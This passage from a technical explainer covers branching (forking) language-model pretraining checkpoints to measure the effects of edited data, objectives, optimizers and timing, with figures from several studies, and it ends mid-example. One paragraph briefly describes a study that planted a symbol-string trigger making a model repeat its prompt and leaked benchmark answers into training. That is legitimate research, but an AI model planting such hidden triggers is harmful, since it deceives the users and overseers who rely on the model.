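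2. Find the documents in $D_t$ that might be responsible. The simplest rule is to look for shared words, such as every document that mentions both "France" and "Paris". A batch of this kind can hold millions of documents, which rules out slow methods such as asking a large model about each one.
3. Edit those documents. To suppress learning, Nadkarni and colleagues replaced them with unrelated documents from the next batch. To promote it, they brought relevant documents forward from the next batch. More than 96% of the replacements had exactly as many tokens as the original, so the text around them stayed where it was.
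4. Train from $M_{t-1}$ on the edited data, with the saved optimizer state and the original learning-rate schedule.
5. Compare the results on the selected questions, and also on questions that the edit should leave alone. If both groups get worse, the edit has damaged the model in general.

The branch effect is the average change in score from $M_t$ to $M_t'$ on the selected questions. The score for $M_t$ should be the average of several reruns on the unedited data, not the original checkpoint's score, because even these reruns differ somewhat from the original. Nadkarni and colleagues, who used three or five reruns for each result, attribute the differences to the way training is spread across several GPUs. On three multiple-choice benchmarks, the selected questions were all ones the original checkpoint had answered correctly, but the unedited reruns averaged only 78.0% to 89.8% on them.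 Comparing the fork with the original checkpoint would therefore attribute to the edit a loss of 10 to 22 points that it didn't cause.

Forks this short are cheap. Bordt and Pawelczyk trained the same 1B architecture on 210B tokens in 15 days on eight H100s. At that speed, a fork of 500 steps (about a billion tokens) takes about 14 GPU hours, or less than $30 at the price used earlier. Getting suitable checkpoints can cost more. Nadkarni and colleagues wanted checkpoints closer together than the released ones, so they first retrained the 1B model for 10,000 steps and saved it every 500. At the same speed, that takes about 290 GPU hours.

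### Which documents teach a model a fact

The first study used ParaRel, a collection of facts with fixed wording, such as "The capital city of Greece is Athens". Nadkarni and colleagues kept the 12 types of fact on which both models did better than chance. They forked the 1B model at steps 1,500 and 2,500 and the 7B model at steps 2,000 and 3,000. Between 62 and 371 facts qualified as targets, depending on the fork. The ranges in the table cover all four forks.

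| Edit | Documents replaced | Tokens replaced | Effect on the target facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove documents that mention both halves of a fact | 0.5–4.7% | 1.0–8.5% | Accuracy falls, but the model still knows many of them |
| Remove documents that mention either half | 17.3–43.7% | 28.2–53.4% | The model learns none of them |
| Bring forward documents that mention both halves | 1.3–9.9% | 2.5–18.3% | Accuracy rises, but not to 100% |

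Accuracy on the other facts hardly changed in any of these runs. This matters most for the second edit, because replacing up to half of all tokens could have harmed the model in general. Nadkarni and colleagues conclude that the model learns a fact because of documents that mention its subject or object, not only those that mention both.

The conclusion is sound but limited, because the second edit removes everything about France, including text that merely makes the model familiar with the word. To find out which of these documents matter, a researcher would have to remove them in smaller groups, and could do so from the same checkpoint with little extra compute.

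Facts in ordinary exam questions don't come as pairs of names, so for MMLU and two sets of science questions, OpenBookQA and SciQ, Nadkarni and colleagues used two search methods to find relevant documents. BM25 ranks documents by the words they share with the question and its answer. DPR uses a neural network to turn the documents and the question-and-answer text into lists of numbers, then ranks documents by how close the lists are. The researchers replaced or brought forward the 1,000 best matches for each question. The figures below are percentage-point changes in accuracy on the selected questions.

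| Benchmark and model | Remove, BM25 | Remove, DPR | Add, BM25 | Add, DPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, 1B | −13.8 | −3.8 | +7.8 | +0.7 |
| MMLU, 7B | −38.0 | −27.7 | +40.1 | +18.3 |
| OpenBookQA, 1B | −18.5 | −10.7 | +7.5 | −1.6 |
| OpenBookQA, 7B | −12.7 | −8.0 | +19.6 | +10.4 |
| SciQ, 1B | −41.5 | −30.4 | +26.7 | +13.9 |
| SciQ, 7B | −30.0 | −25.6 | +47.5 | +37.7 |

Removing documents lowered accuracy in every case, and adding them raised it in all but one. The 7B model gained more from added documents than the 1B model on all three benchmarks. BM25 consistently had a larger effect than DPR. This is consistent with a separate check in which GPT-5 judged a sample of the matched documents and found more relevant ones among BM25's choices. But BM25 also picked longer documents. In the removal runs it replaced 1.6 to 1.8 times as many tokens as DPR did, so some of its larger effect may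 come from changing more of the data.

The matching is rough. In the same check, GPT-5 judged that 9.8% to 61.3% of the matched documents contained enough information to answer the question, depending on the benchmark and search method. Its verdicts agreed only moderately with a human reader's. If an edit has a weak effect, the documents may not matter much, or the search may have missed the ones that do.

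All of these forks start very early in training. By step 2,000, the 1B model had seen about 4B tokens, a thousandth of the 4T in its full pretraining. Nadkarni and colleagues chose this period because the models were learning most of the facts then, and they say the results may not carry over to a finished model. Forking much later will probably have different effects, for reasons the next section discusses.

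### Swapping pronouns

In the gender study, Nadkarni and colleagues tested the Pythia result on newer models. They used WinoBias, a set of 783 sentence pairs in which the two sentences differ only in the gender of a pronoun. Each sentence mentions two professions, and the model has to work out which one the pronoun refers to. They selected the pairs in which the model was right when the pronoun fitted the stereotype for the profession and wrong when it didn't.

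They then found every document that mentioned one of those professions and changed the stereotypical pronouns to the other gender. They used a grammar tool for ambiguous cases such as "his", which becomes "her" in "his book" but "hers" in "the book was his". They made separate forks for mostly male and mostly female professions, starting at step 5,500 for the 1B model and step 2,000 for the 7B model.

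Bias fell in all four cases, and it fell further in the 1B model, which was more biased to begin with. The edit changed between 4.5% and 12.1% of documents but at most 0.7% of tokens, far fewer than most edits in the fact-learning studies. It also did not change each document's subject. Replacing whole documents changes the mix of topics and the frequency of many unrelated words, which makes it harder to tell what caused an effect.

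A small edit makes the comparison precise, but its effect may be too weak to detect. The target sets for the 7B forks were also small, with only 29 and 18 sentence pairs, so a single pair in the smaller set changes the score by more than five percentage points. The agreement between two model sizes, two directions of bias and the earlier Pythia runs is better evidence than any one of these results.

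### Checking whether experiments interfere

Each fork tests one change. Bordt and Pawelczyk, as described earlier, instead combined ten small experiments in one from-scratch run and used forks only to check that the experiments didn't disturb one another. They trained models of 179M, 546M, 1.5B and 2.7B parameters this way. Among other things, they taught the models invented facts about a government on Mars, mixed in synthetic maths problems, leaked benchmark answers, and planted a string of symbols that makes a model repeat its prompt. Five of the ten experiments repeated published work, and all five reproduced the earlier findings.

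Bordt and Pawelczyk's control for their 1.5B model shows how to reuse a released model whose schedule doesn't match. OLMo 2 1B has the same architecture but was trained on a cosine schedule for 4T tokens, so neither its final version nor a raw checkpoint is a fair comparison for a finished model trained on 210B. They trained their model from scratch on edited data, using OLMo's initial weights, data order and learning rates for 90,000 steps, and then lowered the learning rate to zero over another 10,000. For the control, they branched from OLMo's own checkpoint at step 90,000 and ran the same cooldown on unedited data. The results were very close. The edited model had a validation loss of 2.6100, against 2.6088 for the control, and an accuracy of 55.15%, against 55.51%, on 10,000 benchmark questions that the experiments hadn't touched.

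Similar overall performance doesn't rule out interference between two particular experiments. Let $Y_i^{S}$ be the outcome of experiment $i$ when the training data contain the set of experiments $S$. Bordt and Pawelczyk call the experiments independent if

$$Y_i^{\{i\}}\overset{d}{=}Y_i^{\{i\}\cup T}$$

for every experiment $i$ and every set $T$ of the others, where the sign means that the two sides have the same distribution. In words, it makes no difference to an experiment which others share its run. Checking this directly would take a full run for every combination, which is exactly the cost that the method is meant to avoid.

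They check it approximately with forks of 100 steps from the released 1B model at step 100,000. In each fork, the data of one experiment replace about 1% of the training text. They then measure every experiment's outcome, not just the one whose data they used, and enter the changes in a matrix:

$$A_{ji}=Y_i^{\{j\}}-Y_i^{\emptyset}.$$

Row $j$ gives the effect of experiment $j$'s data on each outcome. The diagonal entries should be large, because an experiment's data should affect its own outcome, and the other entries should be close to zero. A final row comes from a fork that uses all the experiments' data at once, in place of about 10% of the text. Its entries should match those on the diagonal.

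Bordt and Pawelczyk first checked that the test could detect interference by applying it to ten benchmarks that they expected to overlap, training on the correct answers to one and testing on the others. They found a lot of interference. For example, training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, raised accuracy on its harder companion ARC-Challenge by 6.2 points. In the actual experiments, every off-diagonal entry was small and statistically insignificant, and the final row was close to the diagonal. They also found no interference in later forks from the 1B model at step 1,000,000 and from models with 7B and 13B parameters.

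The check detects strong, fast interference better than weak or slow interference. Each experiment contributed only about 2M tokens to its fork, in a single burst, whereas in the full run each contributed between 19M and 1.5B tokens, spread over 100,000 steps. A 100-step test could miss an interaction that builds up slowly. Noise could also hide small interactions, since the maths score varied by about a point between checkpoints even with no intervention. The successful replications are reassuring because they come from the full run.

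One of the ten experiments, on verbatim memorisation, couldn't go through the test because it depends on keeping a set of texts out of training from the beginning. In the full run, the model completed 74.4% of these texts word for word although it had never been trained on them in exactly that form, which reproduced a surprising earlier result. The checkpoint, however, had already been trained on the texts many times, and leaving them out for 100 steps made no real difference. (A second memorisation experiment, which inserts random strings, had no such problem.) Bordt and Pawelczyk suspect that other questions about memorisation have the same difficulty, because what a model memorises may depend on all of its training data.

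### Changing the objective

When a fork changes the loss function instead of the documents, a few things need more care.

The training losses of the two branches are no longer comparable, because they measure different things. The researcher has to evaluate both models on the same external measure, such as the ordinary loss on held-out text.

The saved optimizer state also belongs to the old objective. Suppose the new loss has gradients ten times as large. Adam's running averages $m_t$ and $v_t$ both need time to adjust. If the gradients keep the same direction, then after $n$ steps

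$$\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}}=\frac{\beta_1^n+10\,(1-\beta_1^n)}{\sqrt{\beta_2^n+100\,(1-\beta_2^n)}}$$

times the normal step. With $\beta_1$ = 0.9 and $\beta_2$ = 0.95, this never exceeds about 1.1, so the change of scale hardly matters. With $\beta_2$ = 0.999, another common setting, the steps grow to about five times their normal size within 20 steps. Limiting the size of the gradients prevents much of this, and so does a short warmup in both branches.

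Korbak and colleagues tested whether a late change of objective has the same effect as an early one in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023). They used an automatic scorer to rate training text for faults such as toxic language, then tried several objectives that use the ratings. The most successful objective labels each passage as good or bad during training, so that a user can later ask the model for good text. Models trained with such feedback from the start avoided these faults much better than models that received it only after ordinary pretraining.

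The branch effect was smaller than the full-run effect, perhaps partly because the branch had less training with the new objective. Korbak and colleagues describe the late version as learning undesirable behaviour and then unlearning it. If they are right, extra training after the branch point might narrow the gap without closing it. A disappointing result from a late branch is therefore weak evidence against an objective of this kind.

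### When the from-scratch model never learns the task

Sometimes the branch is the only practical design. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, studied whether adversarial training makes a model's internal workings simpler. In adversarial training, an attacker makes small changes to the model's input that raise its loss, and the model learns to predict well in spite of them. The objective mixes the ordinary loss with the loss under attack:

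$$L=(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{clean}}+\alpha\,L_{\text{adv}}.$$

The task was a simple one in which the model should prefer "Mary" to "John" as the next word after a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Elimadi first trained models from scratch on 9.9B tokens. The model trained without attacks reached only 55.4% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. OpenAI's released GPT-2 Small (124M parameters) scored 99.7% on the same 1,000 sentences. A from-scratch comparison would have been uninformative, because neither model could be relied on to learn the task within the token budget. An adversarial version trained from scratch also resisted the weak attack used in its training but collapsed under a stronger one.

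Elimadi started from GPT-2 Small and trained seven models on the same billion tokens in the same order, one with the ordinary objective as a control and six with attacks of different strengths. All seven kept an accuracy of at least 99.4%. In the most robust model, an attack raised the loss by 0.362 nats, compared with 1.642 in the control.

Elimadi then looked for the smallest part of each network that could still do the task, measured by the number of connections between components. To recover 90% of the full network's performance, the control needed 4,000 connections and the robust model needed 1,000. For 95%, they needed 16,000 and 2,000. But at lower levels of performance, the robust model needed at least as many connections as the control. The sizes tested roughly doubled each time, so the ratios between the two models are approximate. Each setting also had only one training run. A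 second pair of models trained on different web text showed the same pattern.

A second task tests whether a model knows that a war must end in a later year than it began, with a score between −1 and 1. GPT-2 Small scored 0.706 and the most robust model scored 0.442, a drop of 0.264. The control, which had continued training without the attacks, scored 0.671, so about an eighth of the drop came from continued training rather than from the attacks.

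This design tests a narrower question than the original one, because GPT-2 Small had already developed its mechanism for the task under ordinary training. The branches show how adversarial training changes that mechanism, but a model trained adversarially from its first step might develop a different one. Elimadi's runs also follow a new learning-rate schedule, with its own warmup and decay, so they are forks only in the broad sense that matched branches share a starting point, and they don't replay part of the original run.

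### Changing the optimizer late

A change of optimizer raises the same question about timing, and it can make the cost of a full run much higher. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, studied an optimizer called sharpness-aware minimization, or SAM. It looks for weights at which the loss stays low even if someone moves them slightly:

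$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\|\epsilon\|\le\rho}\;L(\theta+\epsilon).$$

At each step, SAM first moves the weights a short distance $\rho$ in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. This requires two gradients per step, so SAM uses about twice as much compute as ordinary training.

The aim is a model that forgets less during post-training. If fine-tuning moves the weights by $\Delta$, the resulting rise in the pretraining loss is roughly

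$$L(\theta+\Delta)-L(\theta)\approx\tfrac12\,\Delta^{\top}H\,\Delta,$$

where the matrix $H$ describes how sharply the loss curves around the weights. A flatter region means a smaller rise for the same movement.

A 60M model pretrained entirely with SAM on 192B tokens forgot 80% less than one pretrained with the standard optimizer, AdamW, when both had learned a set of programming data equally well. Watts and colleagues also tried using AdamW for the first 90% of training and SAM only during the cooldown. This adds about 10% to the compute, compared with 100% for SAM throughout, and gave a better trade-off between learning and forgetting than AdamW alone. They write that it recovers "much of" the benefit of a full run with SAM.

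It is unclear how much the results of the full-run and late versions differ, because the main experiments compare each version with AdamW but not with each other. The full-run result also comes from a cosine schedule and the late one from a constant rate with a cooldown, so the two aren't directly comparable. There is reason to expect the late version to work well, because the cooldown itself affects forgetting. Of the cooldown lengths tested, 5% of training gave the least forgetting and 20% gave the lowest pretraining loss.

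At larger scale, Watts and colleagues used SAM only late in training. They started from a 1B model already trained on 4T tokens and ran 50B tokens of midtraining with each optimizer. After fine-tuning, the SAM branch forgot less than the AdamW branch: 31% less on one set of maths data, 22% less on another and 35% less on general instructions. It also lost 40% less of its benchmark score when they compressed its weights to four bits each. They count a fourth dataset, on music, among the improvements in their results but report no improvement on it in their conclusion.

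Before fine-tuning, the SAM model scored slightly worse on the benchmarks (42.9 against 43.2), so a team that evaluated only the base models would have rejected the change.

### Changes that a fork can't test

Forking a run can't test a change that has to take effect before the checkpoint or one that is incompatible with the checkpoint's weights.

A new tokenizer, which changes how text is cut into tokens, is hard to test by branching from a checkpoint. The model holds a list of numbers for every token in its vocabulary. OLMo 2 1B has about 100,000 of these lists with 2,048 numbers each, or about 205M weights. Under a new tokenizer, most of the lists would stand for the wrong piece of text. A researcher can keep the lists for tokens that both vocabularies share and build the others from the old tokens that spell the same text. But the branch then measures how well a model adapts to a new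 tokenizer after learning another one, which is weak evidence of which tokenizer is better from the start. The loss per token also isn't comparable, because the two tokenizers' tokens have different lengths, so the researcher has to convert it to loss per character or byte.

Architecture is a mixed case. Each layer in a modern language model adds its output to a signal that runs through the whole network:

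$$x_{\text{out}}=x_{\text{in}}+f(x_{\text{in}}).$$

A researcher can insert a new layer whose final weights are zero, so that $f(x_{\text{in}})=0$ and the model initially behaves exactly as before. Training can then gradually put the layer to use. The optimizer's running averages start from zero for the new weights and carry over for the others. Replacing the activation function or changing the normalization disrupts the model immediately, so the branch has to use part of its training budget to recover. This gives an undisrupted control an advantage, and no edit to the control would reproduce the disruption exactly.

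Forking can't test a change to initialization, because no checkpoint comes before it. That test needs separate runs from the first step, as does testing anything else meant to come first, such as the initial warmup or a curriculum that starts with simple text. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal et al., 2025) examines how much the initial weights and the order of the data matter across fifty separate pretraining runs.

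Branching very close to the start makes more of these changes testable, but it removes nearly all of the compute savings that justify branching. With eight changes and a control, branching after 1% of the run saves less than 1% of the compute that nine from-scratch runs would take.

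## Choosing the point at which to branch

The same documents can affect a model differently depending on when it trains on them, so an effect measured from one branch point may not hold at another. Recency, discussed earlier, tends to make a late branch overstate what a given amount of data would do in a full run. A late branch also starts from a model that has trained for longer and may learn less from text unlike what it has already seen, which tends to make the branch understate the effect. On most schedules the learning rate is also lower at a late branch point, and the effect of the lower rate is easy to mistake for a change in the model itself.

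### How much of each batch the final model retains

*Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, by Shane Bergsma, Nolan Dey and Joel Hestness, describes a direct way to measure recency. Train a model to the end, then go back through the training batches in order and compute the finished model's loss on each one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{re}}(t)=\mathcal{L}(B_t;\theta_T)$$

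Here $B_t$ is the batch from step $t$ and $\theta_T$ is the final weights. Plotting this loss against $t$ gives a training re-evaluation curve, which is lower for batches the model has retained better. The finished model does about as well on the earliest batches as on text it has never seen. The curve reaches its minimum later in training, then rises again at the end if the learning rate has dropped close to zero, because the last batches hardly changed the weights.

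Bergsma and colleagues measured 600 of these curves on models of 111M to 3.9B parameters, trained on 20 to 1,280 tokens per parameter. The position of the valley depends mostly on the memory of the optimizer, AdamW, which is Adam with weight decay. At each step, AdamW shrinks the old weights slightly and adds a new update:

$$\theta_t=(1-\eta\lambda)\,\theta_{t-1}-\eta\,\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}}$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the weight decay. The final weights are therefore a weighted average of all the updates, in which update $i$ has the coefficient

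$$c_i=\eta_i\lambda\prod_{j=i+1}^{T}(1-\eta_j\lambda).$$

The factor $\eta_i\lambda$ reflects the size of the step, and the product is what remains of it after all the later shrinking. At a constant rate the memory reaches back about $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps. With a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ and a weight decay of 0.1, that is about 33,000 steps, far longer than the 10 or 20 steps covered by Adam's running averages of gradients. As a fraction of the whole run, the memory is

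$$\tau=\frac{1}{\eta\lambda T}.$$

Runs with the same $\tau$ had curves of nearly the same shape, whether that value came from changing the learning rate, the weight decay or the batch size. Even large changes to $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ made little difference.

The coefficients also give a rough answer to a practical question, which is how much of the finished model comes from the branch. Adding up $c_i$ over all the steps after the branch point $s$ gives

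$$1-\prod_{j>s}(1-\eta_j\lambda)\;\approx\;1-\exp\Big(-\lambda\sum_{j>s}\eta_j\Big).$$

The table applies this to a trunk with a constant learning rate and $\tau$ = 0.3, about the value in the study's runs at 20 tokens per parameter.

| Branch, as a share of all training | Weight of the branch, constant rate | Weight of the branch, linear cooldown throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 81% | 57% |
| 20% | 49% | 28% |
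| 10% | 28% | 15% |
| 5% | 15% | 8% |

At a constant learning rate, a branch over the last tenth of training contributes nearly three times its share of the tokens. A cooldown removes roughly half of that contribution. In this example, recency therefore makes up for some, but far from all, of the smaller dose in a late branch.

These percentages describe weights rather than behaviour. Post-training moves the weights very little and changes a model's behaviour a great deal. They also flatter the early data somewhat, because an update can lose its effect even while its coefficient stays large. The loss surface shifts as the rest of the model changes, and a step that once helped with a particular batch may stop helping. Bergsma and colleagues allow for this with a second factor:

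$$\hat{\mathcal{L}}_{\text{re}}(\hat t)=1-c(\hat t)^{p}\,\hat t^{\,m}$$

where $\hat t$ is the fraction of training completed and the curve is scaled so that 1 means no special retention. They fix $p$ at 0.5 and predict $m$ from $\tau$ and the number of tokens per parameter. A larger $m$ means that early data count for less. They fitted the rule for $m$ on 111M models, and the predicted curves still had a correlation of about 0.98 with the measured ones at 3.3B. A team can therefore estimate the curve for its trunk before training it.

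### Where in the run to put the new data

The re-evaluation curve is useful for planning a branch only if its low points are also good places to add new data. To test this, Bergsma and colleagues trained 610M models on 50B tokens, 5B of which came from a mixture containing 30% code. For each of three learning-rate schedules, they trained ten models, each with the code mixture in a different tenth of the run. Under every schedule, the model with the lowest loss on code was the one that received the mixture in the tenth where the curve was lowest.

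One of the schedules cut the learning rate to 1% of its peak after 70% of the run. The code helped more just before the cut than after it, even though the training loss dropped sharply after the cut. A second test used a 3.9B model that had finished its cooldown and trained it for another 18B tokens, including a 1.3B-token block with extra maths. The block helped more halfway through than at the end at all three learning rates tested, though the differences were small.

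The curve also fits some published recipes. Feng and colleagues (2024) got their best results when good data filled the last 40% of training, where the predicted valley lies. OLMo 2 13B was trained on its better mixture for the final 5.7% of training, which also coincides with a predicted valley, but this is weak support because it doesn't include a comparison with other placements.

The curve works well for comparing positions within one run, but a lower value under one set of optimizer settings is only weak evidence that those settings are better. The curve also measures loss on text the model has trained on, so part of the valley may be due to memorisation.

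Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*. Several groups had sorted training data from worst to best and gained little. Luo and colleagues trained 1.5B-parameter models on 30B tokens of web text, either shuffled or sorted by a quality score. Sorting the data clearly lowered validation loss when the learning rate was constant, but most of the advantage disappeared with a cosine or warmup-stable-decay schedule.

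They then varied the length of the decay (0%, 6%, 18% or 37% of training) and, separately, its final learning rate (between the peak of 3 × 10⁻³ and 1 × 10⁻⁵). Sorting helped less when the decay was longer or ended at a lower rate. They argue that a lower rate suppresses the noise in each update, as a cooldown is meant to, but shrinks the signal from the best documents by the same factor.

They tried two remedies. One stopped the decay at about a third of the peak rate, and the other kept the rate constant and averaged the last few checkpoints instead of decaying it. Together with sorting, the two raised the average benchmark score by 1.64% over shuffled data with an ordinary decay. In a setting closer to midtraining, where the good data are used only in a second phase, reordering the data and averaging checkpoints gained 1.2%. These are modest gains at one model size, and the whole 30B-token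 run is shorter than many annealing runs.

In a branch with a linear cooldown, the last quarter of the tokens gets only one-sixteenth of the total learning rate. The branch will therefore understate the value of the candidate data if they are concentrated at the end, and overstate it if they are concentrated at the beginning. Mixing the new data evenly through the branch avoids both errors, as long as the loading software actually shuffles them.

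### Why Llama 3 405B gained nothing from GSM8K

The Llama 3 developers annealed their 8B and 405B models on the training sets of two maths benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH. The 8B model improved by 24.0 points on the GSM8K validation set and by 6.4 on MATH, but the 405B model's gains were negligible. They concluded that the larger model already reasoned well enough without training examples from the benchmarks.

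Bergsma and colleagues have another explanation. The final anneal of the 405B model, the phase of about three steps mentioned earlier, covered 40M tokens in batches of 16M, and the learning rate fell from 8 × 10⁻⁷ to zero. The peak rate had been 8 × 10⁻⁵, a hundred times higher. Together, the anneal's steps amount to roughly 2% of a single step at the peak rate, so it would be surprising if the model had learned anything from them.

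This account of what such an anneal can do is convincing, but it assumes that the GSM8K test used the same settings as the final anneal. The developers kept benchmark training sets out of the data for their released models, so the test must have been a separate run, and they don't give its length or learning rate. If it matched the final anneal, Bergsma and colleagues are almost certainly right. If it was much longer, the developers' explanation may hold, or the model may have had little room to improve on grade-school problems. Annealing the 405B model over a few billion tokens, starting from a higher learning rate, would settle the question.

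The result should be treated cautiously as evidence about model size, because the two models may have had very different anneals. A team whose branch shows no effect can check for the same problem by adding up the learning rate over all the branch's steps. If the total is only a few times the trunk's peak rate, the branch is equivalent to a few steps at that rate and provides almost no evidence about the data.

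### Does an older model learn less?

*Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, by Emmy Liu, Graham Neubig and Chenyan Xiong, includes a direct test of timing. They trained models of 70M and 160M parameters on 128B tokens, starting with web text alone and adding code at a point that varied from 12B to 105B tokens. Code made up between 10% and 80% of the mixture from then on.

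The best share of code depended strongly on when it was introduced. A share of 80% gave the lowest loss on code when introduced early, but was substantially worse than 10% when introduced at 105B tokens. Increasing the share didn't make up for starting later. Loss was higher with 20% from 63B tokens than with 10% from 42B, and higher still with 30% from 84B. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model has a "plasticity window", after which it can no longer adapt to a high share of specialised data.

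The learning rate makes this harder to interpret. All the runs followed the same cosine schedule over the full 128B tokens, so code introduced later was also trained on at a lower learning rate. The last column below, calculated from the published schedule, weights each code token by the learning rate at that point in training, as a fraction of the peak rate.

| Code starts at | Share of code | Code tokens | Rate at the start, as a share of the peak | Code tokens weighted by rate |
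|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12B | 80% | 93B | 100% | 46B |
| 42B | 10% | 8.6B | 85% | 3.0B |
| 63B | 20% | 13.0B | 60% | 2.9B |
| 84B | 30% | 13.2B | 32% | 1.5B |
| 105B | 10% | 2.3B | 10% | 0.08B |
| 105B | 80% | 18.4B | 10% | 0.7B |

Raw token counts are a misleading way to compare the three middle starting points. The model that started at 84B saw 50% more code than the one that started at 42B, but only half as much after weighting. That alone could explain why it did worse. The result at 105B is harder to explain this way, because both models had the same schedule and the one with far more code did worse on code. There must be another cause. That model may have lost adaptability, as Liu and colleagues think, or the abrupt change of mixture may have disrupted it with too little training left to recover. Both models are very small by current standards, and the paper doesn't repeat this experiment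 at 410M or 1B.

In a second comparison in the same paper, one set of models trained on 20% code starting about 12.6B tokens into training, and another trained on 100% code starting at 83B tokens. The late starters trained on about 45B tokens of code, nearly twice as much as the early ones. After fine-tuning on Python, the 160M model with the early start had a loss of 2.134 on Python and 5.079 on web text. The late starter had 2.219 and 5.369, and a model with no code before fine-tuning had 2.314 and 5.254. So late code helped with Python but left the model worse at web text than the model with no earlier code. Because the share of code and the timing both differ, the comparison can't separate their effects.

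Results from the same models show that the length of a branch matters as well as its position. When 20% code was included from step 6,000, the advantage on Python appeared soon afterward. The benefit for web text, which was less forgetting during fine-tuning, became visible only after about 20,000 steps, so a short branch would have missed it.

### The same test at the same learning rate

In *Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) ran a cleaner test of adaptability by training early and late checkpoints on the same new data at the same learning rate. The checkpoints came from OLMo 1B and 7B, earlier members of the OLMo family. The new data consisted of 205,000 biomedical abstracts mixed with 130 paragraphs, each shown ten times, about invented people and things. They then measured how much this training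 raised the probability the model gave to the correct endings of 1,950 test sentences about those people and things, and how far it lowered the model's scores on six ordinary benchmarks.

Later checkpoints gained less from the invented paragraphs and lost more of what they had already learned. Early checkpoints learned most easily but were weak to begin with. Checkpoints from about halfway through training tended to have the best final scores on both the new facts and the benchmarks. This held for two batch sizes, three learning rates, and one or three passes, and also when web text replaced the abstracts.

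Kim and colleagues link the decline to what they call knowledge entropy. The feed-forward layers of a language model, which sit between its attention layers, combine a large set of stored vectors, and each input determines how much of each vector to use. If $p_i$ is the average share of vector $i$ in a layer, that layer's entropy is

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$$

and the knowledge entropy of the model is the sum over its layers. High entropy means that the model draws on many vectors, and low entropy means that it relies on a few. It fell steadily during training. Kim and colleagues think new facts then have to overwrite vectors that are already in heavy use, so the model learns less and forgets more.

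Entropy correlates very strongly with learning (0.94) and forgetting (−0.96), but so would anything else that changes steadily during training. An intervention is more informative. Scaling up the half of the vectors that the final checkpoint used least generally improved both learning and retention, but not to the level of a mid-run checkpoint with the same entropy. Doing the same to early or middle checkpoints tended to reduce performance. Low entropy therefore probably explains at most part of why the final checkpoint learns and retains less.

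Differences in learning-rate history still confound this comparison. The rate had fallen a long way by the last checkpoints, so resuming them all at the same rate raised it much more for late checkpoints than for early ones, and re-warming can itself cause forgetting, as described above. Repeating the test on checkpoints from a constant-rate trunk would remove this problem. The evidence that older models adapt less is reasonable, but none of these studies has yet separated a model's age from its learning-rate history.

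### When the trunk has stored facts in the wrong form

Data introduced late in training can sometimes fail for reasons unrelated to the learning rate or the model's general adaptability. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained small models from scratch on short biographies of 100,000 invented people to find out when a model could answer a question such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?" after seeing only her biography. In each experiment, they trained the model on questions and answers about half of the people and tested it on the other half.

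| Training data | When the questions came in | Accuracy on the other half |
|---|---|---|
| One biography per person | From the start | 86.6% |
| One biography per person | In fine-tuning afterwards | 9.7% |
| Five varied biographies per person | In fine-tuning afterwards | 96.6% |

With one biography per person, the model could recite the text almost perfectly, but fine-tuning couldn't teach it to answer questions about the same facts. Making the model larger or training it longer didn't help. When each biography appeared in five versions, with different wording and order, adding the questions late in training worked better than adding them early had with a single version.

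To see why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to predict a person's details from the model's activations at different points in the biography. When the model had been trained on one version of each biography, a classifier could predict the employer only about 2% of the time until just before the employer appeared in the text. The model had apparently tied each fact to the sentences before it. When the model had been trained on varied biographies, a classifier could predict nearly all the facts as soon as the person's name had appeared. Fine-tuning can use facts stored this way because a question supplies little more than the name.

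A branch that adds questions and answers to a trunk of the first kind would show almost no effect, although the same data would have had a large effect if included from the first step. A longer branch wouldn't reveal the missing effect. The contrast is less worrying for ordinary models, because the from-the-start runs contained four times as many question entries as biographies, a far higher share than in any real mixture, and because the web describes most well-known facts many times in different words. The danger is greatest for rare facts and for synthetic documents that repeat one template. Rewriting those in varied forms before they go into the trunk is an easy precaution.

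### Matching the branch point to the question

To make a decision about midtraining or the cooldown, a team should branch from the point where that stage will begin, or from the most recent checkpoint in the constant-learning-rate phase if the run hasn't got that far. The adaptability the model has lost by that point is part of what the team wants to measure.

A checkpoint from around the middle of the run seems to be the best start for adding new facts to a model that will get further training anyway, judging by Kim and colleagues' results. They define the middle as halfway through the learning-rate schedule and say that its exact position is an open question. If the team has to start from the finished model, it will probably need more repetition or more replay data than a test on a mid-run checkpoint would suggest.

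To study how a model learns something, researchers need to branch just before the learning happens, as Nadkarni and colleagues did with their early forks. If they had forked much later, the model would already have known the facts, and removing the documents would have had little effect.

Estimating the effect of data used throughout pretraining calls for branching as early as the budget allows. In *To Code, or Not to Code?* (2024), Aryabumi and colleagues at the AI company Cohere studied code both in pretraining and in the cooldown. A branch at the start of the cooldown directly measures the effect of code in the cooldown, but it could rank the options for pretraining as a whole incorrectly. In Liu and colleagues' runs, the share of code that was best early in training did worse near the end than a small share did.

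The same applies to documents meant to shape a model's values, for which researchers have also compared early and late insertion.

### Using two or three branch points

A team can find out whether timing matters by repeating its experiment at several points on the trunk, say after 25%, 50% and 75% of training. The branches should otherwise match in the number of new tokens, their share of the data, the length of the branch and the learning-rate schedule. This is much easier with a constant-rate trunk, because results from a cosine trunk will have the same ambiguity as the table of code starting points above.

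Each branch point needs its own control, because a model trained for longer scores higher even before new data is added. Testing one dataset at three points therefore takes six branches. For a 7B model trained on 10B tokens per branch, at the rates used earlier, the six branches take about 2,200 H100 hours, or $4,400. That is three times the cost of testing at one point, but still a small part of the cost of a from-scratch run.

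Here is an invented example with two datasets. The figures are branch effects in percentage points, each with a standard error of 0.5.

| Branch point | Dataset A | Dataset B |
|---|---|---|
| 25% of training | 3.1 | 4.6 |
| 50% | 2.9 | 3.0 |
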